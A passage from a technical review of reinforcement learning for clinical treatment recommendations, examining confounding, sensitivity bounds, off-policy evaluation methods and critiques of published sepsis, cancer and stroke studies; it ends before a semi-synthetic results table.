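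The remaining option is to combine the records with a small randomised trial, using the trial to measure the records' bias. A trial with 200 patients in each group has a standard error of about five points, which is too large to detect a five-point effect, let alone show who benefits. Pooling it with 100,000 records would be useless, because the records are so much more precise that the estimate would stay at −4.95. But if the trial gives +5 and the records give −5, the records are 10 points too low. If the records show −8 in milder patients and −2 in sicker ones, adding 10 points gives corrected effects of +2 and +8.

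That correction assumes the bias is the same in both groups, or changes in a simple way that a small trial can estimate. In shock, the bias may well be larger in the sickest patients, where the doctor's impression matters most. Every corrected figure also includes the trial's uncertainty of about ten points either way. A trial can't measure bias in people it didn't enrol. The hormone trial included few younger women, the group Kallus and Zhou describe as most likely to benefit, so any correction for them would be an extrapolation from older women.

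### Choosing Γ, and when to give no recommendation

Researchers can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the data, because $\Gamma$ describes something nobody recorded. To choose a value, they usually hide each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a study in which smoking changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A researcher who believes that no hidden variable has more than twice the explanatory power of smoking might choose a $\Gamma$ of 3. In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that hiding any single variable changed the odds by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.2, except for strong predictors such as age.

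Hiding variables one at a time can make confounding look weaker than it is. Heart rate, lactate and blood pressure overlap, so removing one changes little while the others remain. An undrained abscess may not overlap with any recorded variable. It is safer to hide groups of related variables together and to ask intensive-care doctors what unrecorded information they act on. In the 1,000-patient example with severe and mild cases, hiding severity changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 4. A designer who suspects a hidden factor as important as severity needs a $\Gamma$ of 4, at which few estimated effects would keep their sign.

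An outcome that the treatment can't affect gives a minimum for $\Gamma$. If vasopressin appears to change the rate of broken bones *before* admission, $\Gamma$ has to be at least large enough to explain that apparent effect.

Kallus and Zhou also suggest training a policy at each of several values of $\Gamma$ and checking its worst-case result at the others. In the hormone data, a policy trained at 1.05 could do worse than the baseline if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. Designers can instead report the tipping point, the value of $\Gamma$ at which the recommendation changes, and let readers judge whether a hidden factor could be that strong. E-values express a similar threshold on another scale. In either case, designers should settle the plausible range of $\Gamma$ before they see which values produce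 a recommendation.

For the woman in shock, the tipping point is 1.13. Almost any intensive-care doctor could name an unrecorded reason for giving vasopressin that changes the odds of treatment by more than that factor, so the program should make no recommendation. It should also make none when too few similar patients received one of the treatments, or when the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm. Kallus and Zhou accept that if nothing is known about the hidden factors, $\Gamma$ is infinite and no one can safely claim that any policy improves on the baseline.

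The estimate is unreliable because doctors acted on information the program doesn't have, so abstaining both avoids a mistake and gives the decision to someone who has that information. Zhao argues that an uncertain system should act differently, by deferring to a clinician, collecting more information or restricting the available treatments, and that the threshold for doing so should depend on how reversible the action is. Ordering another lactate test is an easy way to delay a decision, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait for one.

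If a designer enters a reward of zero in the training data wherever the treatment effect is unknown, the program treats the treatment as having no effect and may plan a whole course of care on that basis. It is better to remove the unsupported choice in those states and have the program assume that clinicians will decide there as they usually do. Reports of the program's estimated benefit should then include the share of patients for whom it abstains. A program that abstains for nine in ten patients may still be useful for the rest, and the cases where it abstains show where trials are most needed.

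## Examining a published system that uses this reward

In August 2025, Qin and colleagues at the University of Houston described a complete decision-support system with a treatment-effect reward. A follow-up paper in June 2026, with co-authors from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, added records of patients with ovarian cancer. In both papers, the team reports higher returns than standard methods. But every method in the 2025 comparison was trained on the same reward, so the results compare learning algorithms and don't show whether the reward helped.

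### How the system works

The 2025 data are synthetic and come from a program Qin and colleagues wrote to generate 10,000 patient courses of up to 50 steps each. Each patient has ten features, such as blood pressure, glucose, oxygen saturation and age, all on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step a simulated doctor chooses among three drugs, a combination and a placebo. The doctor is more likely to choose a glucose-lowering drug when glucose is high and less likely to choose the placebo when oxygen is low. The outcome at each step combines a penalty for abnormal values, a bonus when key vital signs move towards normal, and a deduction for the treatment.

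The system learns three models from these courses. The first is a *digital twin*, a patient simulator that predicts the next state from the patient's history and treatment. It averages five networks and lets each feature change by at most 0.05 per step. The second, an outcome model, predicts a treatment's immediate outcome. Its training includes an adversarial penalty, which can make a model discard the patient's severity, as explained earlier. The third is a batch-constrained policy, limited to treatments that the simulated doctor gave often enough to similar patients.

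The system then moves to a stream of new patients. Five Q-networks estimate the value of each treatment, and the system picks the treatment with the highest average estimate. If the estimates differ too much, it asks an expert. Safety rules check vital signs and contraindications before any treatment is given. After every 20 new expert labels, the networks train for another 20 steps, so the policy keeps changing while in use.

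As printed, the online rule considers all five treatments and drops the batch constraint. Only the expert queries and safety rules can then keep a patient from receiving a treatment with little support in the data. The online results cover speed, query rates and safety but not returns, so the published returns describe only the constrained policy.

The query rule also depends on how the designer writes the reward. For each treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the size of their average, and it requests help if any ratio exceeds about 0.2. Suppose the average estimates for two treatments are 30 and 29, each with a standard deviation of 5. The ratios are about 0.17, so the system doesn't request help, although the gap between the treatments is small compared with the disagreement among the networks. If subtracting a reference lowers both values by 28,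 the ratios rise to 2.5 and 5 and the system requests help, even though the choice between the treatments is no harder.

### The reward in words and in equations

The abstract of Qin and colleagues' paper describes the predicted-effect reward, with a conservative reference, but the equations never subtract a reference prediction. They give an outcome prediction and then standardise it:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\hat\mu(s,a) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

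Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward in the training data. The formula subtracts the same number for every patient, whereas a treatment effect subtracts what this particular patient could expect on the reference. Here are the two rewards for two invented patients, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Patient | Predicted outcome on drug | Predicted outcome on placebo | Standardised prediction for drug | Effect of drug |
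|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1.5 | 1.4 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Ill | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The standardised prediction is higher for the stable patient, who barely benefits. As with any subtracted baseline, this makes no difference for a single decision. Over a sequence, the printed formula may be the better reward, because summed immediate effects can favour letting a patient fall ill. Its standardisation is still a problem when courses end early, as the synthetic ones do when oxygen falls very low.

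Qin and colleagues refer to a supplement and state in their reproducibility checklist that a code appendix contains all the source code, but the lab's web page for the paper has only the abstract and the authors' names. The published text doesn't settle whether the code subtracts a reference prediction at a step the equations omit, or whether the policy trained on predicted or recorded outcomes. The reference is probably the placebo, but the text mentions only "a conservative choice" among the treatments. The 2026 successor describes its treatment scores as benefit relative to a reference treatment, but that doesn't establish what the 2025 experiments used.

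### The synthetic results

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained policy (the team's system) | 37.73 | 11.01 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 37.51 | 11.61 |
| Double deep Q-network | 36.71 | 11.57 |
| Deep Q-network | 36.70 | 11.02 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 16.26 | 36.63 |

The system's average return is 0.22 higher than that of the nearest baseline, a difference of about 2% of one standard deviation. The 95% interval for its return, 35.26 to 39.47, contains the averages of three of the four baselines, and only the fourth, conservative Q-learning, is clearly worse.

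All five methods, including the erratic conservative Q-learning, also have a safety rate of 99.9%, so this measure does not distinguish between them. The figure is hard to reconcile with the stated rules. The permitted range for glucose is 0.3 to 0.7, and patients' initial values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so about a third of patients should start outside the range. If each of these patients failed the check just once in 50 steps, the safety rate would be only 99.4%. The reported rate presumably covers only a narrower type of violation, such as giving contraindicated drugs.

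The online comparison is also puzzling. The system consulted the expert in 13.0% of cases and ended with 1,620 labels, while the deep Q-network did so in 15.5% and ended with 920. If each query yields one label, the system processed about 12,400 cases and the deep Q-network about 5,900. Yet Qin and colleagues state that all methods received the same sequence of patients. Unless there is another explanation, the query rates come from streams of different lengths and aren't directly comparable.

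The outcome model is less accurate for placebo ($R^2$ of 0.666) than for the four active treatments (0.868 to 0.917). This is the most important result for the reward because, if placebo is the reference, every effect the system calculates depends on the model's least accurate predictions.

A reference prediction that is too low makes every alternative look better by the same amount. If the placebo prediction is 0.3 too low for some group of patients, and the best drug makes them 0.1 worse than placebo would, the drug appears to help by 0.2 and the system gives it. The error distorts the decision whether to treat at all, which is where a cautious reference is supposed to protect the patient. Over many steps, a policy could also learn to steer patients into states where the placebo prediction is too low.

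The $R^2$ may be low because the placebo patients are more alike, not because the model predicts their outcomes less accurately. The simulated doctor avoids placebo when oxygen is low, which could reduce the variation among these patients. If the model's error variance is 0.1 for every treatment, $R^2$ is 0.90 in a group whose outcomes have a variance of 1, but 0.67 in a group whose outcomes have a variance of 0.3. Reporting the average error for each treatment would show which explanation is right. That error would still be measured only on patients who got placebo, whereas computing the reward requires placebo predictions for patients who got something else, including those with low oxygen.

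### The ovarian cancer results

The 2026 successor adds 587 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour genetics and clinical records. These patients had 2,552 treatment events involving 47 treatment combinations, an average of 4.3 per patient and 54 per combination. Common regimens such as platinum with a taxane probably account for many of these events, which would leave very few for the rarer ones. The system achieved a return of 33.26, compared with 14.06 for a baseline.

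That return is hard to interpret. The 2025 experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which barely reduces the total of 4.3 rewards, so the rewards would have to average nearly 8 to reach it. If they are standardised, a typical treatment decision would have to turn out almost eight standard deviations better than the average one in the records. More likely, the simulated courses are much longer than the real ones. Over 50 steps, an average reward of 0.84 would be enough, but about 45 of those decisions would come after a typical patient's record has ended, when the simulator is predicting from its own earlier predictions.

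The return is not a number of months or a chance of survival either. In the sample report for clinicians, the top-ranked treatment has a predicted response score of 0.0086 relative to the reference. If a patient received that score as a reward at every step forever, the discounted total would be 0.86, so the scores and the returns seem to be on different scales.

The team also compared the system's recommendation with the recorded treatment for five patients, and the two matched every time. One of the five outcomes is "tumour-free" after eight days. They present the matches as alignment with practice, not as proof that the treatments were best. A policy restricted to what doctors usually did will often agree with them, and it can improve on their care only where it disagrees, so cases of disagreement would have been more informative. Specialists in gynaecological cancer found the recommendations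 generally plausible. This is useful evidence about whether doctors could work with the reports, but it doesn't measure benefit to patients.

Confounding is a serious concern in these data. An oncologist may give a frail patient platinum alone instead of two drugs, and only patients who survive long enough receive a fourth course. The team acknowledges that unmeasured confounders may bias the results and that the system has had no external or prospective validation. They describe their findings as support for a cohort-specific system within a learned simulator. In 2025, Qin and colleagues also listed reliance on the simulator's fidelity as a limitation. Both concessions deserve more than a brief mention because the returns come from that simulator.

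### Scoring a policy inside the model that taught it

Qin and colleagues score each policy by running it in the digital twin and adding up the outcome model's predictions. If the outcome model overestimates a drug's benefit, a policy trained on its predictions learns to prefer that drug, and the same error then raises the policy's score in the evaluation.

Suppose all five treatments are equally good, and the model's errors for them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. (The outcome model's typical error in the synthetic data is about 0.33 standard deviations, though part of that is chance variation in outcomes.) The best-looking treatment will seem 0.35 better than average. Over 50 discounted steps, a policy that always picks it earns a return of about 14 in the model, even though it is no better for patients than any other choice among the five treatments.

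A robotics survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), explains why a model used to train a policy cannot certify it alone. Training has fitted the policy to the model's errors, which an audit must find. A related shortcut is to read a policy's value from its own Q-function. In Rhee's stroke data, this gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than those from a separately fitted evaluation. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) also uses a learned simulator, but checks it against three other estimators and warns that it can give optimistic estimates where data are sparse.

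The twin explains about 83% of the variation in the next state ($R^2$ = 0.83), although its reported one-step errors are inconsistent, with a mean squared error of 0.0163 in one test and 0.00045 in another. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that when a simulator cannot represent reality exactly, training it to minimize one-step error can make it misrank policies. The paper illustrates this with two simulators of diabetes. The one with the smaller error ranks constant high or low insulin above a plan that adapts to the patient, because it is wrong about when glucose enters the healthy range. The theorem shows only that misranking occurs for some reward and set of policies, not that it occurs here, but an $R^2$ of 0.83 is still little reason to trust a lead of 0.22.

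Confounding in hospital records adds a problem that accuracy tests cannot detect. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that even unlimited records cannot certify a twin's predictions about treatments without an assumption such as no unrecorded confounding. But records can sometimes prove those predictions wrong. Suppose 60% of patients got a treatment and 70% of those survived. If everyone had got it, overall survival would have been between 42% (if all the other patients had died) and 82% (if they had all lived). A twin that predicts 90% is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat.

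Cornish and colleagues applied a version of this test to Pulse, an open-source physiology simulator, using records from more than 11,000 sepsis patients. They found errors in ten quantities, including overestimates of blood glucose and underestimates of skin temperature. A close match with the records can be misleading, because in one comparison a prediction close to the recorded values failed the test while one further away did not. The test has little power when treatments are rare. If 2% of patients got a particular drug combination, the possible range for survival is 98 percentage points wide, and with 47 combinations, many would be at least that rare.

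For the synthetic experiments, the team could more simply have run the policies in the program that generated the patients, since it contains the true outcomes. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this. It generates records from patient simulators, trains policies on the records alone and then scores them in the same simulators.

In the 2026 experiments, a pre-trained outcome model also stands in for the expert. This model might underestimate a drug's benefit because the earlier patients who received it were frail and their frailty was not recorded. When the Q-networks' estimates for that drug differ, the system would query the expert and receive the model's low prediction. Training on that answer would bring the networks' estimates closer together, so the query rate would fall while the error remained. A real oncologist might have known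 about the frailty. Query rates on the ovarian data ranged from 39.9% to 57.4% across methods, which indicates how often a system would interrupt a clinician but doesn't measure what it would learn from the clinician's answers.

### Analyses that would test the reward

A simulator can earn trust for a specific purpose. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, cite a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in place of animal trials for testing automated insulin control, after extensive validation against clinical data. For any claim that one treatment is better than another, they ask for an effect defined in advance, an imitation of a target trial, checks on support, sensitivity analyses and comparison with randomised evidence. For this system, much of the work could start with the existing synthetic data:

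1. Train the same batch-constrained policy on the recorded outcome, the standardised prediction and the effect relative to placebo, then score all three by the generating program's own outcomes. Only this comparison isolates the reward.
2. Run the existing policies in the generating program too, alongside the simulated doctor and a policy that always gives placebo. The published table contains neither of these two comparisons.
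3. Use the program to calculate each treatment's true effect relative to placebo, and compare it with the predicted effect. Report the errors separately for patients who rarely get placebo.
4. Hide oxygen saturation from the learner while the simulated doctor continues to use it. The doctor currently seems to act only on recorded features, so the experiments don't test the system against hidden confounding.
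5. In the ovarian data, report how many patients received each combination, and limit simulated courses to lengths that the records support. Learn the policy from some patients and fit the evaluation models to others, an approach that *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) also uses. Splitting the patients doesn't remove confounding, so the team should also report the tipping point for each recommendation.
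6. Let the generating program answer the expert queries in the synthetic experiments. In the cancer data, ask oncologists which treatment they would choose and why, before they see the model's prediction. Their reasons may reveal which confounders the records omit.

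## Testing whether a policy's gain comes from treatment or from prognosis

Researchers can also score a learned policy on real patients' records instead of in a simulator. A common error in this off-policy evaluation is crediting the policy with the good prognosis of patients who happened to get the treatments it recommends.

### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. Each patient's weight multiplies, over all her decisions, the policy's probability of the recorded treatment divided by the doctors' probability of it:

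$$w_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the patient's total discounted reward. If the policy allows only one treatment in each state, a patient whose doctors ever departed from the policy has a weight of zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much less variable. The method requires correct propensities, support at every decision and no unrecorded confounding, but it doesn't require an outcome model.

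The *effective sample size* measures how many patients the estimate really rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out that this number depends only on the weights, not on the rewards.

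*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step, and these patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. One estimator rated never treating anyone as the best of the policies compared, because the only patients who matched it had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors. In theory, large weights on severely ill untreated patients would correct this, but the records contained too few such patients.

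A designer can check whether the weights have made the groups comparable. In the 1,000-patient example, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones were severely ill, and the right weights bring both shares to 50%. If a faulty model gave everyone a propensity of 0.5, the weighted shares would still be 80% and 20%. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis set-up, with 25 treatments and up to 18 steps. They conclude that either such studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too noisy over so many steps, and that in either case the studies can't be called statistically robust. The noise is unsurprising, since 25 treatments allow 390,625 sequences over just four steps. Spear and colleagues also describe the check as a test for hidden confounding, which seems too generous,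 because propensities that are correct given the record will balance the recorded features even if doctors also acted on something unrecorded.

### Fitting a Q-function to judge the policy

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the weights by fitting a new Q-function for the policy under test. Each round trains a model to predict the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state under that policy, as estimated in the previous round. After enough rounds to cover a whole stay, FQE estimates the policy's value by averaging the fitted Q-function over patients' first states, with the policy choosing the treatment.

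*Direct Q-values* come from the Q-function learned along with the policy, so they are inflated by picking the highest of several noisy estimates. FQE takes no maximum because the policy is already fixed.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 policies in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. The last column shows how well each method ranked the policies, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

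| Method | Main requirement besides no unrecorded confounding | Typical failure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Correct propensities and many matching patients | A few patients decide the result | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator | A correct model of how patients change | Errors build up over a stay | 0.66 |
| FQE | A model able to represent the policy's Q-function, and support | Extrapolates without warning | 0.89 |
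| Weighted doubly robust | Correct propensities or a correct Q-function | Unstable weights | 0.64 |
| Direct Q-values | As for FQE, with no error for the maximum to exploit | Too optimistic | Below 0.3 |

The conditions were favourable because the simulated doctors picked treatments at random in 10,000 stays, so there was no confounding and plenty of support. Ranking similar policies correctly is also easier than showing that the best of them beats the doctors.

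Practice has improved since then. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) averages three FQE models for each policy and keeps them separate from the model that selects treatments. It also reports a doubly robust estimate with and without a cap on extreme weights. Methods that agree may still share an error, and Zhao recommends reading agreement as a diagnostic because the estimators have assumptions in common. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that results changed with the evaluation metric and how the problem was formulated. They also criticise the field's lack of simple baselines.

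### A stroke registry and fourteen rewards

Rhee's study of Korean stroke patients tests how much an FQE result depends on the reward. The main analysis covers 44,894 people admitted to 20 hospitals from April 2018 onwards with ischaemic stroke, in which a clot or narrowing cuts off blood to part of the brain. The policy chooses treatment in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its six options combine antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins or leave them all out. At discharge, doctors prescribed dual antiplatelet therapy to 58.9% of patients and an anticoagulant alone to 2.5%.

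The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale score at three months, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward is minus one-sixth of this score, with a further penalty of 0.3 for death and a bonus of 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. Apart from the penalty and bonus, each extra point on the scale lowers the reward by 0.167. The reward also includes a term for the change in stroke severity over the first 24 hours, which is missing for about 80% of patients.

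Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithm on a common reward, and none showed a clear gain over the doctors. The main comparison then used conservative Q-learning. Of the 14 rewards in the study, these six matter most:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| Standard with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
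| Outcome minus predicted prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome minus predicted prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 | 0.843 |

The deterioration penalty subtracts 0.2 from the reward if a patient's stroke severity score worsens by at least four points within 72 hours. With this penalty, the policy seems clearly better than the doctors, although its gain of +0.0101 corresponds to only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. After *residualisation*, which means subtracting the predicted prognosis, no clear gain remains. The intervals are probably too narrow because they reflect variation between 15 overlapping training runs on the same patients.

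Rhee crossed two choices in a factorial design to find out which part of the reward was responsible. The paper doesn't list the top-right number below, but it follows from the average effect Rhee reports for residualising the outcome (−0.0101).

| | Raw deterioration penalty | Residualised penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw three-month outcome | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Residualised outcome | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

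Residualising both the outcome and the penalty (top left to bottom right) lowers the estimate by 0.0076. Residualising the outcome first lowers it by 0.0167, which is 218.6% of that net change, and residualising the penalty then raises it by 0.0090. The percentage exceeds 100% because the second step partly reverses the first, so it doesn't mean that confounding was twice as large as the apparent gain. It also depends on the order of the steps. If we residualise the penalty first, the outcome step accounts for a little under half of the net change.

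### What the other analyses found

Importance sampling gave no usable estimate, because the effective sample size under the standard reward was 94 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. With only two decisions, a weight that large means the model of the doctors' behaviour assigned some recorded treatment a probability below about one in 30 million. A doubly robust estimate differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain in question.

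Rhee therefore relied on FQE as the least problematic method. But a tiny effective sample size also means that the policy often recommends treatments that few similar patients received. FQE has to extrapolate for those patients, and its output doesn't show when it has done so.

Rhee also compared treatments directly in 32,583 patients, using doubly robust estimates without reinforcement learning. Recurrence of ischaemic stroke was 0.3 percentage points lower with statins, 0.3 points higher with dual antiplatelet therapy, and 0.7 points higher with anticoagulants in patients with atrial fibrillation. None of these differences was statistically significant (p between 0.12 and 0.23). Recurrence of any kind was significantly higher with anticoagulants, by 1.0 points, which Rhee attributes to confounding by indication and a comparison group of only 527 patients. If so, confounding could also be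 hiding a benefit in the other comparisons. The analysis also tests one treatment at a time, whereas the policy's gain depends on which patients get which treatment.

Rhee tried to use hospitals as an instrument, taking each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as the source of chance variation in treatment for 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 patient features also differed significantly with it, when chance alone would produce one or two. Hospitals that prescribe more anticoagulants evidently differ in other ways, so the estimate has no causal interpretation. Its interval was also wide, from −1.06 to +1.21.

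### Why subtracting a prognosis should change nothing

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. When the outcome is the reward, the reward also depends on severity, so a good prognosis can look like a benefit of treatment in the evaluation. Rhee distinguishes this from ordinary confounding by unrecorded factors, and argues that the guarantees of reward-shaping theory don't apply when the reward itself contains a confounding pathway.

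However, this subtraction cannot change the true gain. As with the baselines discussed earlier, subtracting a function of features recorded before the first decision shifts the values of two fixed policies by the same amount, because both start with the same patients. This holds however strongly the outcome reflects severity. If the estimated gains differ, either something else changed between the two evaluations or at least one estimate is wrong.

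Besides being residualised, the three-month reward also drops the death penalty and the bonus for a good recovery. If a policy prevented one extra death per 100 patients, the penalty alone would add 0.003 to its gain under the standard reward, which is nearly the whole difference between +0.0069 and +0.0033. But the one-year rewards never had these terms, and the estimated gain fell with residualisation there too.

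Rhee also seems to have retrained the policy for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% when the reward changed. It isn't calculated from the rewards, so the policy must have changed too, unless Rhee refitted the model of the doctors' behaviour. If Rhee did retrain the policy, the table compares different policies.

The prognosis model also had more information than the evaluation, with 743 features compared with 421 for the policy and FQE. To see why this matters, suppose a drug with no effect goes to 80% of mild patients, who average 0.8 on some outcome, and to 20% of severe patients, who average 0.4. If half of all patients are mild and the Q-function doesn't include severity, it predicts 0.72 for giving everyone the drug. Usual care averages 0.60, so the policy appears to gain 0.12. Subtracting a prognosis that includes severity removes this gain. Adding severity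 to the Q-function would also remove it, without changing the reward.

Some of the extra features may not have been available at admission, although Rhee describes all 743 that way. The account of how the 421 were selected lists discharge disability, length of stay and discharge destination among the variables removed from the same pool, which suggests that the prognosis model could still use them. Acute treatment can affect all three, so subtracting a prediction that depends on them would remove part of a real benefit. The model's accuracy also suggests that it uses information from after admission. Its $R^2$ is 0.70 at three months and 0.75 at one year, and forecasts made at admission aren't usually more accurate for later outcomes.

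Finally, a model can have the right features and still adjust badly. Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without statins, using 719 of the 743 features, and found a benefit of +0.0355. Subtracting the predicted prognosis reduced it to +0.0088. No policy was involved and the features were nearly the same, so the drop suggests poor adjustment, which is plausible because 90% of patients got a statin. But another appendix reports the benefit without subtraction as 0.006 points on the Rankin scale, whereas +0.0355 is equivalent to 0.21 points. The comparison is weak evidence unless this discrepancy can be explained.

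"Reward-embedded confounding" is probably a new name for failing to adjust properly for severity, combined with changes in the policy and the reward. Rhee's practical advice still holds. If residualising changes the estimated gain of a fixed policy, a designer shouldn't trust the original estimate.

A small experiment could distinguish between the explanations. The designer freezes one learned policy and evaluates it under both rewards, keeping every other term the same. If the two estimates now agree, retraining or the dropped terms caused the original difference. If they agree only after the designer adds the prognosis model's extra pre-treatment features to the evaluation, those features were the cause. If they still disagree, the Q-function fits badly or the sample is too small.

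### How much real benefit the subtraction removes

A prognosis under usual care already includes some of the treatment's benefit, so subtracting it can hide a real effect. Suppose the drug in the last example raises the outcome by 0.10. Mild patients usually get it, so their predicted outcome is 0.88, and a treated mild patient has a residual of only 0.90 − 0.88 = +0.02. Severe patients have a predicted outcome of 0.42, so a treated severe patient has a residual of 0.50 − 0.42 = +0.08. The residual averages +0.032 among patients who got the drug and −0.032 among those who didn't. The difference is 0.064, which is 36% less than the true effect of 0.10.

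Rhee estimates this loss at 24% to 26% in simulations and 27% from a formula based on how well patient features predict statin treatment. Dividing +0.0033 by 0.73 to correct for the 27% loss gives +0.0045, or 0.027 points on the Rankin scale. Rhee notes that the loss could be larger if the benefit varies between patients.

The loss occurs only if the later comparison ignores severity. Among mild patients, treated patients score +0.02 and untreated patients score −0.08, so the difference is the full 0.10. An FQE model that includes every feature in the prognosis model and fits well should avoid the loss. The 27% therefore shows roughly how large the problem is in a simple comparison, but it doesn't apply directly to the policy's gain.

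### An E-value of 18 for a tiny effect

An *E-value* states how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio:

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 2.4. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be 2.4 times as common among treated patients and also raise the risk by a factor of 2.4. If it were weaker in one respect, it would have to be stronger in the other.

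Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101. Because the gain then vanished after residualisation, Rhee concludes that E-values can miss confounding inside the reward. It is true that an E-value concerns unrecorded factors and assumes that the analysis has already adjusted for the recorded ones. But the figure of 18.37 comes from an unusual conversion, which Rhee acknowledges is non-standard:

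$$RR=\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

This measures how precise the estimate is, so a tiny effect gets a very large E-value if the standard error is small enough. Rhee's standard error depends on how many of the 15 training runs count as independent. For the same gain, the E-value is 18 if three runs count as independent, 36 if five do and 302 if all 15 do.

VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced E-values in 2017, convert a difference in averages to an approximate risk ratio with $RR\approx\exp(0.91\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The gain of +0.0101 is about 0.06 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.7, so $d$ is 0.036 and the E-value is about 1.2. Even if the whole gain came from the third of patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagree, the E-value would be about 1.4. A conventional E-value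 would have shown that very weak confounding could explain the result, so this study isn't an example of a sound E-value being falsely reassuring.

### Rhee's six-step checklist

Rhee turns the experience into a checklist for clinical studies of this kind.

| Step | Criterion | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fitted Q-evaluation | Report it, and don't interpret direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large | 5 to 131 times as large |
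| 2. Support | Effective sample size of at least 10%, and doubly robust and FQE estimates within 0.02 of each other | 0.21% and a gap of 0.055 with the standard reward; 2.5% and 0.007 after residualisation |
| 3. Unrecorded confounding | Report an E-value, which is necessary but not sufficient | 4.70 with the standard reward, 18.37 with the deterioration penalty |
| 4. Prognosis in the reward | Repeat the evaluation with a residualised reward | No clear gain left |
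| 5. Other causal methods | Compare with analyses that don't use reinforcement learning | No significant fall in ischaemic stroke recurrence |
| 6. Subgroups | Check that patterns are stable, and treat them as hypotheses | Larger effects in severe strokes; a pattern across hospitals vanished after residualisation |

Rhee based the checklist on one registry, wrote it after seeing the results, and leaves external validation to future work. None of the three widely cited clinical studies assessed with the checklist had reported FQE.

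Some steps need changes before others adopt them. The 10% threshold is a rule of thumb, and the number of patients also matters, since 10% of 200 patients is only 20 people. Step 3 should use the conventional conversion. Step 4 should use a frozen policy, because otherwise a change in the estimate may only mean that the program learned a different policy.

### Tests with a known answer

A *negative control* is an analysis whose correct result is zero, or a policy that should do badly. Gottesman and colleagues used the second kind to show that a popular graph can make a bad policy look good. The graph plots mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient got. For the learned policy, mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, but the graph had a similar U shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.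 Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses appears to agree with the treatment of patients who survived.

The predicted prognosis is a good negative control for a treatment-effect reward. The designer uses it as the only reward and runs FQE on the frozen policy and on the doctors' policy. Treatment can't change a prediction made from admission data, so the true gain is zero. If the estimated gain is +0.004 and the gain on the real outcome was +0.007, more than half of the apparent benefit could come from prognosis. An estimated gain near zero doesn't rule out confounding by factors missing from the prognosis model.

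A *semi-synthetic test* keeps the real patients and treatments but generates new outcomes with a known effect. Rhee did this for statins, with the following results on the Rankin scale, where lower is better:
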